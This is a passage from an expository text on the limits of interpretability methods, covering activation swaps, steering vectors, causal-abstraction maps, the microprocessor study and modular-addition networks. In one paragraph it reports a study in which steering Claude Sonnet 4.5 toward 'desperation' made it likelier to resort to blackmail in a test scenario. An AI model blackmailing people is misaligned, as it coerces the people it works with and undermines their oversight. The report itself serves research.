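Makelov and colleagues describe how a swap can succeed even though the network does not use the swapped activity. This illusion requires two directions in the same layer. They call one disconnected, because activity along it differs between the two inputs but has no effect on anything later. They call the other dormant, because activity along it could change the output but is the same for both inputs. The search can combine the two into a direction that seems to carry the variable and control the output.

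In the simplest case, the layer's effect on the output equals its activity in the dormant direction:

| | Disconnected | Dormant | Layer's effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First input, whole layer swapped | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First input, swapped along the combined direction | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The combined direction points equally along the disconnected and dormant directions. The two inputs differ by 2 in the disconnected direction, and the swap adds half of that difference to each value. This changes the first input's values from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), giving the dormant direction a value it has for neither input. Swapping the whole layer has no effect, because it copies the second input's dormant value, which is also 0.

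Directions with no effect are common in language models. The small version of GPT-2 has layers where 3,072 units feed into only 768 values, so at least 2,304 independent directions among those units have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on such a layer while GPT-2 continued sentences like the "Mary and John" ones. They found a direction that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They found another direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, and further experiments supported that direction's role.

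The illusion may also affect attempts to edit facts in a model. Researchers can sometimes change a model's answer by editing weights in a place where the old fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is nearly equivalent to swapping activity along one direction, so it can work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit is then no evidence that the researcher found where the model stored the fact.

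One check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. In the table, this leaves only the dormant direction, where the two inputs have the same value, so the swap stops working. Another check is to compare the effect of swapping one direction with the effect of swapping the whole layer. However, a mismatch does not prove an illusion, because the rest of the layer may normally counteract that direction's effect.

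In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and others argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, since some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They also argued that the cases Makelov and colleagues had found in practice were artefacts of how that team had trained and evaluated the directions.

The disagreement is partly about how to describe the layer. We can replace the two directions in the table with their sum and their difference. Activity along each new direction differs between the inputs and affects the output, but the two effects cancel. On this description, the swap changed one of two opposing signals so that they no longer cancelled, rather than creating a new signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it unlikely that so many layers would contain pairs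 of signals that cancel perfectly. Their argument is persuasive for GPT-2's layers, where the surplus of disconnected directions explains the result without any such pairs. It does not show that opposing signals never exist, and evidence that the two signals sometimes fail to cancel on ordinary inputs would support the description in terms of opposing signals.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Satchel Grant and colleagues showed more generally that common swapping methods often produce activity outside a network's normal range. Some of these departures are harmless because they lie in directions that do not affect behaviour, while others activate hidden pathways and change what the network does. They also modified how the swap is trained to keep the resulting activity closer to normal.

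A swap is meant to combine parts of two original states, so the resulting activity can be within the normal range without reproducing either state. In the matching circuit, neither input in the table produces B1 = 0 and B2 = 0 together, but the input 1, 0, 0, 1 does. A researcher can therefore compare the activity after the swap with the activity that this third input produces. In the illusory case, there may be no ordinary input that produces similar activity.

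The same concern applies to stimulating brains. Robinson and colleagues checked that the responses evoked by their light were weaker on average than the cells' natural responses. But the light activated reward-zone cells while the mouse could see the middle of the corridor, a combination that would rarely occur without stimulation.

### Steering a language model

Steering is closer to electrical stimulation than swapping is. The researcher chooses a direction *v* and adds some amount *c* of it to a model's activity *x*, which becomes

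*x* + *cv*

In *Activation Addition* (2023), Alexander Turner and colleagues took the difference between a model's activations for "Love" and "Hate" and added a multiple of it while the model continued the words "I hate you because". The continuation became affectionate. As with electrical current, the effect depends on the amount. A small addition may do nothing, and a very large one makes the text incoherent.

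It might seem natural to steer with the weights of the decoder that best detects a concept. But in the earlier example of a signal mixed with a heartbeat, the best decoder had weights of 1 and −1 for the two channels, although the signal changed only channel 1. The effect of adding either direction depends on what the later stages read:

| What later stages read | Effect of adding the decoder's weights (1, −1) | Effect of adding the signal's pattern (1, 0) |
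|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel 1 minus channel 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Channel 1 plus channel 2 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the signal's pattern to the activity always has the same effect as a real signal, because it changes the activity in the same way. Adding the decoder's weights instead may have a larger effect, the same effect or none, even though the weights decode the signal perfectly in every row.

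In experiments on language models, methods that detected a concept well differed in how much they could influence the model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark took the difference between a model's average activations for true and for false statements. This difference classified statements about as well as other linear decoders did, but shifting activations along it had more effect on what the model treated as true. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, compared methods on hundreds of concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models. A linear decoder and the difference between averages both detected concepts in text well, but the difference between averages steered the models much better. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered them better than either.

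Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found a similar separation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering — If You Select the Right Features* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded to a recognisable pattern in the input, and others had a recognisable effect on the output, but few did both strongly. Discarding the features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. A researcher who names a feature after the texts that activate it may therefore be wrong about what turning it up does.

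Steering also works inconsistently from one input to the next. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Joschka Braun and colleagues derived steering directions from several kinds of prompt. The directions from each kind moved the model's answers the intended way on average, but moved them the opposite way for many inputs. Steering was more reliable when the examples used to derive a direction all differed in much the same way. A direction could therefore have the intended effect on average even if it represents something narrower than its label, or a mixture of things that only sometimes includes what the label names.

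Even reliable steering can be weak evidence of what a direction represents if the researcher checks only which words the model produces. A direction that raises the probability of "wedding", "bride" and "cake" will make a model write about weddings, whether or not the model uses it to recognise that a text is about a wedding. Effects on decisions are more informative. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic steered the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with directions for different emotions. In a test scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, adding the direction for desperation made blackmail more likely, and adding the direction for calm made it less likely.

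This result is hard to explain as a direct effect on vocabulary, because blackmail is not a synonym for desperation. But a direction that represented urgency, or having few options left, could produce the same change. To tell these readings apart, researchers would need situations in which a desperate character would act differently from one who is merely in a hurry. Similarly, researchers who stimulate MT need to test a monkey's judgements of depth as well as of direction of motion.

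## Proofs that rival interpretations can pass the same tests

Before running a swap test, a researcher has to decide which part of the activity counts as which variable. If any choice is allowed, incompatible theories can pass every swap test on the same network. Philosophers met an older version of this problem when they asked what makes it true that a physical object, such as a brain, is running a particular program.

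### Rocks and walls that run programs

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, for four seconds. A rock in the sun is never in the same physical state twice, because its molecules move and it slowly warms up. Call its states during the four seconds 1, 2, 3 and 4. If "A" means "1 or 3" and "B" means "2 or 4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the program does. If "A" means "1 or 2" and "B" means "3 or 4", the rock goes through A, A, B, B, so it is running a different program at the same time. John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

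Putnam extended the argument to programs with inputs and outputs. Anything that gives the right outputs for its inputs would then count as running every program that gives those outputs. One calculator might add by carrying digits and another by looking up answers in a table, but each would count as running both programs. An engineer could therefore learn no more about which program a calculator runs by opening it up than by watching its display.

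David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. WordStar would have done something else if the user had pressed a different key, whereas Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did. But Chalmers found that an object with a clock and a dial can also meet this requirement, because the clock gives every moment its own state and the dial records where the run started, so someone could write a mapping that covers every possible run. The state of a real program usually consists of many variables, so Chalmers also required each variable to correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts to affect one another as the variables do. A rock is very unlikely to have parts arranged like that.

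### Redescribing a circuit

Geiger and colleagues make Chalmers's requirement precise with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. A system carries out an algorithm if a researcher can translate its states into the algorithm's variables in such a way that

τ(system after intervention *i*) = algorithm after intervention ω(*i*)

where τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The strictest version gives each variable its own group of units. Trained networks seldom keep variables apart in this way, so Geiger and colleagues let the researcher first redescribe the activity in new coordinates, provided that the redescription is reversible and so loses nothing. The function that does this is the alignment map.

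Redescription can rescue a theory that an ordinary swap refutes. In the rival to the matching circuit, an idle unit carries B1 (whether the first two inputs match) but sends its output nowhere, and an answer unit works out the result directly from all four inputs. Swapping the idle unit changed nothing. But suppose the researcher reads B1 from the idle unit, and reads B2 (whether the last two inputs match) as 1 whenever the idle unit and the answer unit have the same value:

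| | Idle unit | Answer unit | Read as B1 | Read as B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second input (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First input with B1 from the second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both readings are correct for every input. To change B1 without changing B2, the researcher now has to change both units. The answer unit then goes to 1, as the matching algorithm predicts when B1 equals B2, and every other swap also gives the predicted answer. Interchange intervention accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, although the circuit, including its idle unit, is unchanged.

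### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is not limited to small circuits. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task perfectly, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one by one, as is true of texts and digital images.
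2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
3. Each layer has some state that would lead the network to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Three inputs to the matching task are enough to show how. Imagine a network whose hidden layer holds two numbers. The later layers answer 1 if the first number is positive and 0 if it is negative. The second number only identifies the input:

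| Input | B1 | B2 | Right answer | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (−1, 1) |
| Q: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (−1, 2) |
| R: 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 3) |

The map translates each hidden state into a code that contains the input's name twice, so the hidden state for P becomes (P, P). The researcher treats the first position as B1, since B1 can be looked up from the input's name, and for P it is 1. The second position holds everything else. Replacing P's B1 with Q's produces the code (Q, P).

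No input produces this code, so whoever writes the map can choose which hidden state it stands for. The algorithm combines B1 = 0 from Q with B2 = 0 from P and predicts the answer 1, so that person can have the map translate (Q, P) into an unused hidden state with a positive first number, such as (1, 4). The network then answers 1, as predicted, and the theory passes the test.

The same network can pass for a different algorithm. Suppose a rival theory holds that the network stores the fourth input value as its intermediate variable and works out everything else at the end. The two theories predict the following answers:

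| Input kept | Variable taken from | Prediction if the variable is B1 | Prediction if it is the fourth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 1 | 1 |
| P | R | 1 | 0 |
| Q | P | 1 | 1 |
| Q | R | 0 | 1 |
| R | P | 0 | 1 |
| R | Q | 1 | 0 |

The two theories predict different results for four of the six swaps, yet both can be right about all six. Each theory has its own map, so "take the variable from R and put it into P" means a different physical change under each.

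The assumptions guarantee that this trick works for any number of inputs. Every input produces different activity, so the activity identifies the input. If the inputs can be listed, so can the swaps, while each answer has a continuous region of hidden states that lead to it, so the map never runs out of unused states. The network has to solve the task because, when nothing is swapped, the map translates a state into its code and back without changing it, and so cannot correct a wrong answer.

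Sutter and colleagues give reasons to think these conditions are often nearly met. They prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the type of network behind language models) almost certainly keep all inputs distinct when their weights are random. They also compared a small trained network's hidden states for 1,280,000 random inputs and found no two the same, a result that held when they repeated the test with ten different random seeds. The third condition can fail for language models with large vocabularies, though in practice nearly every word seems to remain reachable.

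The lookup map appears to meet Chalmers's conditions. It covers what would happen under every swap, and each variable has its own coordinate. Requiring each variable to be a physical part of the network would exclude the map, because each coordinate's value depends on the whole layer. But that requirement would also exclude some of the best-supported findings in the field, including the matching circuits that Geiger and his co-authors found in trained networks only after rotating the activity.

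### Maps fitted to random networks

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, replacing the linear directions of distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network.

One task was to supply the recipient's name in sentences like the "Mary and John" ones. The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four Pythia language models of different sizes, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest had learned the task by the end of training.

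The flexible map gave near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy in models of all four sizes while their weights were still random. The two small models fitted the algorithm less well after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training had concentrated their activity in a few directions, which made it harder for the map to recover the input.

These random models fall outside the theorem because they don't solve the task. Without intervention, a random Pythia model does not tend to name the right person, so the algorithm does not describe what it does. The right answers after a swap depend on the map, which learned from a million examples which hidden states lead to which names. Researchers should therefore check that a model can do the task unaided before swapping anything. This check would rule out the random models, but it would not help with a model that does the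 task by some other method.

Sutter and colleagues also used the matching task, with four objects of four numbers each. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the matching algorithm fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network stored B1 and B2. With flexible maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated a location. In a network with random weights, the most flexible maps still reached more than 80%.

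One algorithm's accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first object into its intermediate variable and does all the comparing at the end. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, at least for any countable set of inputs, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason. When they fitted the map to only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples. When they used 1,280,000, it never exceeded 55%, even on the examples it was fitted to. The reversible network was probably too small to store such a complicated function.

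The arrangement of the hidden states probably made the job harder. In the third layer, the two closest states with the same values of B1 and B2 were about 0.0003 apart, while the two closest with different values were about 0.015 apart. The network had placed inputs that it could treat alike close together, and a map that recovers the exact first object has to separate them again.

Reversible networks learned maps that worked almost perfectly for every algorithm except the one that copies the first object. Geiger and colleagues describe the required interventions as strikingly difficult to find and say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them, but this is true only of that algorithm. The difficulty of finding a map therefore does little to rule out a false theory.

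### Too little evidence and too many causes

An explanation is identifiable if the available observations and interventions single it out. To test whether this holds, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions of binary inputs in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). The networks were small enough that they could list every candidate explanation instead of stopping at the first good one. They found that several subsets of a network's connections could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single subset could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, each potentially in more than one place.

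Even very simple functions leave room for this. Suppose the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and the algorithm first calculates two yes-or-no variables, neither of which is already the answer. Of all the possible pairs of variables, 12 would work. If we treat a variable and its opposite as the same, three remain:

- "the first is on" and "the second is on"
- "only the first is on" and "only the second is on"
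- "at least one is on" and "both are on"

All three algorithms give the same answers to all four possible inputs, so a researcher who saw only the answers could not tell which algorithm produced them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why an explanation might not be identifiable. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. This was the problem for the observer who saw only ten of the hundred objects, none of which separated colour from shape. The second is overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the behaviour. If an agent eats whenever A or C is on, an account that mentions only A predicts its meals perfectly, and so does one that mentions only C. Recording more meals would not help, because each account describes a real cause but omits the other.

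The paper recommends addressing underspecification by allowing only certain kinds of explanation, such as simple ones, and addressing overdetermination with more targeted interventions, such as silencing A and C together. Without a remedy, the explanation a researcher reports may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random starting point of a search.

More swaps would not rule out the lookup table, because it contains an entry for every swap. Ruling it out requires a limit on the maps or evidence other than swaps.

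### Restricting maps to linear ones

Most researchers already use linear maps, which only rotate the activity, and this rules out the trick with the rival circuit. For the trick to work, putting B1 from the second input into the first must raise the answer unit from 0 to 1, and so must the opposite swap. But a linear swap moves the activity by equal and opposite amounts in the two cases, so if one swap raises the answer unit, the other lowers it.

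Sutter and colleagues tested the restriction on networks they had trained to implement a known algorithm. The networks received three pairs of objects and had to report whether the middle pair and at least one other pair matched. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, separately checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and then checks whether either result is true. The other checks the middle pair once, checks whether either outer pair matches, and then checks whether both results are true. The two algorithms are logically equivalent. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the first algorithm's variables in their second layer and others to hold the second algorithm's variables there.

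| Planted algorithm | Accuracy for the planted algorithm, linear map | Accuracy for its rival, linear map | Accuracy for both, flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the middle pair twice | about 100% | about 75% | almost 100% |
| Checks the middle pair once | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, whereas flexible maps hardly distinguished it from its rival. This is good evidence for using only linear maps, but the test favoured them because training had put each variable into its own group of units, where a linear map could easily find it.

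The name-identification task also gives some support to linear maps. As the largest Pythia model got better at the task, linear maps became more accurate, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues admit that this inclines them towards the linear view, though they say they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. But linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can contribute some of the answer.

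The restriction to linear maps also relies on the assumption that networks store the relevant variables linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a clear exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of the activity and its place in the sequence in the size of the activity, with the symbols layered like an onion. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would have missed this encoding.

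Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. But they expect researchers will have to deal with more complicated arrangements, and cite work from 2026 on the shapes that models naturally produce. They also doubt that one restriction will suit every kind of system and task. Some neuroscientists think arbitrary linear maps between brain recordings and models are too permissive, while others think they are needlessly strict.

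### Penalising complex maps

Instead of banning non-linear maps, a researcher could make a theory pay for the complexity of its map. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed something similar for decoders in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Applied to alignment maps, it would mean choosing the theory with the lowest value of

bits needed to describe the map + bits needed to correct its errors

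Suppose a lookup table needs one bit for each swap and makes no errors, while a compact map needs 2,000 bits, plus about 0.08 bits per swap to correct its errors on about 1% of swaps. For 1,000 swaps, the lookup table needs 1,000 bits and the compact map about 2,080. For 10,000 swaps, the lookup table needs 10,000 bits and the compact map about 2,800, so the lookup table loses its advantage as the evidence grows.

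This would be less effective against a map that carries out the algorithm itself. Such a map would recover the input from the hidden state, compute what the algorithm predicts after the swap, and output a state that makes the network give that answer. If the inputs are easy to recover and the algorithm is simple, the map could be short. It could also work on swaps that weren't used to fit it.

The complexity of a map also depends on the language in which the researcher describes it. A rotation is simple to describe in a language that has a word for rotations, and nothing about the network determines which language to use. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about complex decoders and never settled it. They conclude that researchers have no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy without an assumption about how networks store information.

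Comparing maps of different complexity can still be informative. In the largest Pythia model, a reversible network with eight layers fitted the name algorithm at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers fitted it perfectly only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. Training therefore changed the model in a way that made the algorithm easier to find, which a researcher who tried only the most flexible map would have missed. The comparison distinguishes a trained model from a random one, but it doesn't establish how simple a map must be before the algorithm counts as the model's own.

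### Predicting what the system will do next

Geiger and colleagues instead accept the theorem. On their view, a network does carry out every algorithm that some reversible map can match to it, because each such map would give a researcher perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But most of these matches lack explanatory value. Besides explaining behaviour they have already observed, people usually want to know what the system will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training, and a good explanation should help them predict it.

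Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. If the child does this by judging each pair as same or different and then comparing the two judgements, and can also tell up from down, they should do just as well with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If they fail, the state that seemed to represent "the same" represented at most sameness among the things in the original test.

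The best experimental support for this criterion comes from testing on new names. In the main experiment of Sutter and colleagues, the map was fitted and tested on different sentences, but the same names could appear in both sets. When they tested on entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random Pythia model. For the trained model, the flexible map remained perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The map's earlier success on the random model had probably depended on memorising how that model scrambled particular names.

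New inputs similar to those used to fit a map are a much weaker test. Sutter and colleagues calculated their main accuracies on inputs they had not used to fit the maps. In the networks with planted algorithms, the flexible maps generalised to these inputs for both the planted algorithm and its rival. A map that itself carries out the algorithm would also generalise, so a high score on new swaps doesn't establish that the network uses the algorithm.

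It therefore matters that the criterion concerns what the system does when nobody intervenes, because the map has no part in that behaviour and cannot supply the right answer. A theory that a random Pythia model tracks who is giving something to whom would predict sensible continuations of new sentences, but the model would produce nonsense.

However, logically equivalent algorithms give the same answer to every possible input. If a network always did the task with three pairs of objects correctly, testing it on new objects could not reveal whether it checked the middle pair once or twice. Researchers would have to look at its mistakes or at how it learns. For example, they could train it to treat two slightly different objects in the middle pair as a match, using only examples in which the first pair matched and the last did not. If the network checks the middle pair once, it should also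 treat those two objects as a match when the last pair matches and the first does not, but it might not do so if it checks the middle pair separately for each side.

Such an experiment would test a claim about one network and one kind of training, and it could fail to decide between the theories if training changed both checks together. But choosing a different map would not be enough to make either theory pass, because the researcher would observe what the network learned without translating its activity.

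## Evidence from systems whose workings are known

Researchers who decode, silence or swap activity in a brain or a language model usually can't check their conclusions, because nobody knows how the system works. But they can test the same method on a system whose workings they do know. If the method misleads them there, a similar result from a brain needs other support. Testing on a known system can show both whether the method detects what is there and whether it finds things that aren't, while testing on random networks can show only the latter.

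A system whose workings are known can be a machine people designed, a trained network small enough to examine completely, or a network researchers built around a mechanism they chose.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I computer, and an almost identical chip ran Atari's video game console. Engineers photographed the chip through a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and wrote a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and wire. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used this simulation to test standard methods from neuroscience. They ran the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and treated each game as a behaviour.

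Electrical engineers know how to explain the chip well. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, interprets it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The circuit that adds them consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would produce this description.

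They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. (The published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.) No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so a researcher who called those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors" would be mistaken. Each belongs to a simple circuit such as an adder, and losing it stops a game only if the game needs that circuit while starting up. A transistor that stops only one of these three games might well stop a fourth game too.

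Jonas and Kording looked for tuning by treating each time a transistor switched on as a nerve pulse and comparing the rate of these pulses with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular angles. But none of the five the paper shows as examples is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably arose from a confound, the stage of the game, which affects both the brightness and what the chip is doing.

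The correlations between transistors were also misleading. Most pairs in a sample of 64 were barely correlated, which suggested that the transistors worked independently, but a model that assumed independence badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. Real neurons also combine weak correlations between pairs with strong overall coordination, and neuroscientists often hope to use this pattern to learn how neurons interact. The chip produces very similar statistics with much simpler interactions. Its regions also have their own rhythms, as brain areas do, but these are by-products of the computation.

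Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another, gave partly correct results. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it suggested communication between two parts of the instruction circuitry that work independently.

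Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns, then compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip uses both signals, so the analysis of correlations did identify variables that matter. But an observer who found them would still not know how the chip adds two numbers.

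Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is very different from a brain. People designed the chip, it has only one type of transistor, and it does exactly the same thing every time. Neurons vary, behave unpredictably and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Brains can also compensate for damage, which this chip cannot. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. They had complete recordings and could disable any transistor precisely, and they see little reason to think the methods would be more informative about brains.

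The microprocessor example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that more data alone would solve the problem, but it is less convincing about lesions. A processor can run any program, and Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall mostly in the program in memory, not in the transistors. An animal's skills depend partly on the connections between its neurons, which evolution and learning have adapted to those skills. A neuron that matters to only one behaviour is therefore more likely to be specialised for it than a transistor that matters to only one game. The chip shows that a component can matter to only one behaviour without being specialised for it, but not how often this happens in brains.

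Jonas and Kording accept that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, because a whole game uses many circuits at once. They also note that someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Their experiment therefore tested the methods as ways to explore a system without a specific theory, and the methods might do better at testing an existing theory.

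### Two ways to add numbers on a circle

On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and AI researchers have trained many small networks to add in this way, usually with a larger number in place of 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used 59. The network learns its own list of values to stand for each number, and these lists usually end up placing the numbers around a circle:

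number *a* is at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*)

Here *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. Neel Nanda and colleagues had examined a similar network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) and found that it adds numbers by adding their angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. They found that other networks have the same kind of circle but use a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm. These networks take the point halfway between the two numbers and work out which line through the centre of the circle it lies on. On an ordinary clock face, with angles measured from 12, the two algorithms work like this:

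| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 180° and 210° | 30° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30° and 210° | 240° | none | 0 |

The directions 15° and 195° are opposite ends of one line, and every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on that line. The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then at the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. The networks reduce the problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it was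 right 32.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% with three. A Clock network with three circles was always right.

The algorithms also give different scores to a possible answer *c*:

Clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza score makes the network less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means that the difference between the two numbers fully determines the score of the right answer. The value was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. When they kept one circle at a time in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output scores. The Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still accounted for about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock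 formula might have dismissed the other 25% as noise.

A decoder would find a circle in both networks, so finding one doesn't show which algorithm a network uses, or even that it uses the circle much. The Pizza network had three more circles that were clearly visible in its values for the numbers but played little part in its answers.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem describes how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of units narrows the answer to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and only the right answer fits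 all the groups.

The remainder account is compatible with the Clock and the Pizza because they describe different parts of the computation. The Clock and the Pizza describe how a network gets from two points on one circle to their sum, and the remainder account describes how several circles together single out an answer. To predict which sums a damaged network would get wrong, a researcher would still need to know whether it used the Clock or the Pizza.

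### Rival explanations of networks that combine shuffles

Researchers disagreed for longer about a related task. There are 120 ways to shuffle five items, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to identify the single shuffle equivalent to the pair, so there are 14,400 possible questions.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network does this with matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers that can describe a movement, such as a rotation, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for one movement followed by the other. On this account the network converts shuffles *a* and *b* into matrices *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

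tr(*ρ*(*a*) *ρ*(*b*) *ρ*(*c*⁻¹))

where *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's main diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, undoing it leaves everything where it started, and the matrix for no movement has the largest possible sum.

Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for their theory of how the network worked. Two patterns that the theory predicts accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 output scores. Removing the parts that the theory relies on destroyed the network's performance, whereas removing the rest did no harm and often helped.

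In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found that each unit divides the shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move item 1 to a particular place. Suppose a unit tracks whether item 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves item 1 to some place and adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the unit, depending on the place. The second shuffle moves the contents of some place to place 5 and adds the negative of that place's value. The total is zero exactly when item 1 ends up in place 5.

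The unit passes on its total only when the total is positive, so whenever it is active, item 1 is not in place 5. Other units with the signs reversed are active when this total is negative. Together, units for all 25 combinations of item and place can rule out every wrong answer.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 such networks and found both the matrix structure and the cosets in every one, so both teams had correctly described individual units. But neither explanation fully accounted for how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how units that only add their inputs and discard negative totals could multiply matrices. The coset explanation was consistent with many sets of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

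Wu and colleagues propose that the matrices move a fixed set of points onto one another, as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners onto one another. For five items, the simplest useful set has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each unit handles one pair of points, so the network needs at least 25 units for this set. This explains why networks learn one family of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another, which the earlier work had left unexplained. The less common family needs ten points and therefore at least 100 units.

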